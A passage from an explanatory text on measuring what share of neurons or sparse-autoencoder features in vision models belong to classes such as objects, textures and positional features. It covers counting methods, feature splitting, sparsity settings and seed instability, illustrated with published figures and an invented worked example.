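The two methods can rank networks differently. The slides by Zhou and colleagues give both the number of object detectors and the number of distinct objects they detect for AlexNet and ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network. The order of the slides suggests that the figures belong to the training sets as follows.

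| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Scenes | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Scenes | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |

The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object detectors than the one trained on scenes, but they cover fewer distinct objects. Among the networks trained on scenes, ResNet has almost ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they cover only twice as many distinct objects.

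The number of distinct concepts depends on how specifically researchers describe what each unit detects. In the 2014 scene network, Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit detects a particular type of lamp, so a team that writes "lamp" for all six will count one concept, while a team that writes "table lamp" or "chandelier" could count six.

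The number of units that detect an object also reflects the training task. Across objects, this number correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how many kinds of scene the object is the most useful clue for. A large share of object features may therefore mean that objects were useful for the task rather than common in the pictures.

A third option is to weight each feature by how often it fires, which estimates what a typical patch activates. A fourth is to weight it by its influence on the model's output. To estimate influence, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses attribution patching, which for a single feature amounts to

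$$I_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - z_i')$$

where $m$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its average score for all classes, $z_i$ is the feature's activation, and $z_i'$ is its median activation over the dataset. The feature is influential if the score changes steeply with its activation and the activation is far from its usual value.

Each of the four methods ranks the classes in a different order in this invented layer of 1,000 features. The third column gives the average share of patches on which a feature fires, and the fourth gives its average influence when it fires, in arbitrary units.

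| Class | Features | Distinct concepts | Patches per feature | Influence when active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 600 | 160 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Texture | 300 | 200 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Positional | 100 | 40 | 1.5% | 1 |

Multiplying the number of features by how often each one fires gives the average number active on a patch: 0.6 for objects, 0.9 for textures and 1.5 for positional features. Multiplying again by influence gives 2.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The shares are then:

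| Class | Of features | Of distinct concepts | Of activations | Of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Texture | 30% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| Positional | 10% | 10% | 50% | 31% |

In this layer, object features are the most numerous and have the most influence, texture features cover the most distinct concepts, and positional features account for the most activations. Positional features can correctly be described as half of the layer or as a tenth of it, as long as the denominator is clear.

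Real SAE features also vary enough for the choice to matter. In the 2025 study, features that fired more often tended to have higher average activations, so adding up activation strengths would favour these features even more than counting how often they fire. The intermediate layers often had two groups of features, one much more active than the other. If the two groups contain different classes, counting features and counting activations could give very different results in those layers.

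Features also differ in how much they influence the model's output. When the researchers kept only the most influential features in the supervised ViT, the model retained 94.1% of its normal class score, averaged over different numbers of features, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. These figures include the study's improvements to the basic method of estimating influence. A class could therefore contain a large share of the features but have little effect on the model's answer. Influence also depends on the task, since a feature that matters for estimating depth may be useless for naming objects.

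### How the shares depend on the SAE

A network has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many features its SAE has. A larger SAE often divides a broad feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has ten object features and ten texture features. A larger one splits each object feature into five, so that "dog" becomes five groups of breeds, but doesn't split the texture features. Object features rise from 50% of the total to 83%, although the network hasn't changed.

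Counting distinct concepts would reduce this effect if the labellers wrote "dog" for all five features, but not if they named the breeds. Counting activations is less sensitive to simple splitting, because the five features together fire about as often as the original did. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the larger SAE can also add features for things the smaller one missed.

The share of features in each class also depends on $k$, the number of features that can be active at once. An SAE that can use two features for a patch with a red circle may represent it as "red" and "circle", which belong to "colour" and "shape". If it can use only one, it may learn a feature for red circles, which would probably go under "miscellaneous". Sparsity settings could also change the polysemantic count. In InceptionV1, greater sparsity pressure weakened Gorton's leftover curve feature, which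 a labeller might have called polysemantic.

Reconstruction error isn't enough to settle these choices. The 2025 team trained SAEs with a range of sizes and found that one formula fitted the error $L$ in every layer, explaining at least 99% of its variation:

$$L(f, k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_f \ln f + \gamma \ln k \,\ln f} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

$f$ is the number of features, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. An SAE with more features and a smaller $k$ can have the same reconstruction error as one with fewer features and a larger $k$. Both could meet the team's 15% limit but have different shares of features in each class.

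This also complicates comparisons between layers, because deeper ones generally need a larger $f$ or $k$. With the same settings everywhere, the SAEs would reconstruct some layers worse than others, but adjusting the settings means using different SAEs for different layers. A team could repeat the count with a second setting in a few layers. If object features still become much more common with depth, the trend doesn't depend on the choice of settings.

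Two SAEs with the same settings can learn different features, because training starts from random numbers. The most direct evidence comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets these numbers. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK SAEs, the type used for the eleven-class scheme, depended more on the seed than an older type did.

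Leask and colleagues (2025) also studied language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and found that features of a large SAE often break down into combinations of more general ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If vision features behave similarly, one SAE could have a single object feature for Granny Smith apples while another has separate features for "green", "round" and "fruit".

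Two sets of features can differ and still have the same share in each class, just as two random samples of a city's residents can have nobody in common but the same average age. There is some evidence of this stability in the neurons of vision models. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet several times from different random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts each time. That result concerns neurons and total counts, so it doesn't show whether the share of each class is stable in SAEs.

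Testing this would require training several SAEs with different seeds and labelling a random sample from each. Suppose five SAEs for the same layer give object shares of 15%, 18%, 22%, 27% and 31%, with 200 labels each. The standard deviation of these shares is 6.5 points. Sampling alone would produce about 3 points, so differences between the SAEs account for the rest:

$$\sqrt{6.5^2 - 3.0^2} \approx 5.8$$

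A 95% interval from one of these SAEs would be too narrow for the whole layer, because it includes only the 3 points. Labelling 200 features from each of several SAEs would help with the other 5.8 points, which come from variation between SAEs, but labelling 2,000 from a single SAE would not. Five SAEs give only a rough estimate of this variation, but that is better than assuming it is zero.

Researchers can also make the SAE more stable. To study DINOv2, Fel and colleagues used an archetypal SAE, in which every feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This rules out directions far from anything the model produces, and they describe this SAE as a stable variant. But a stable SAE doesn't necessarily give the right shares. It could split dogs into the same five groups of breeds every time, which would overrepresent objects in every run.
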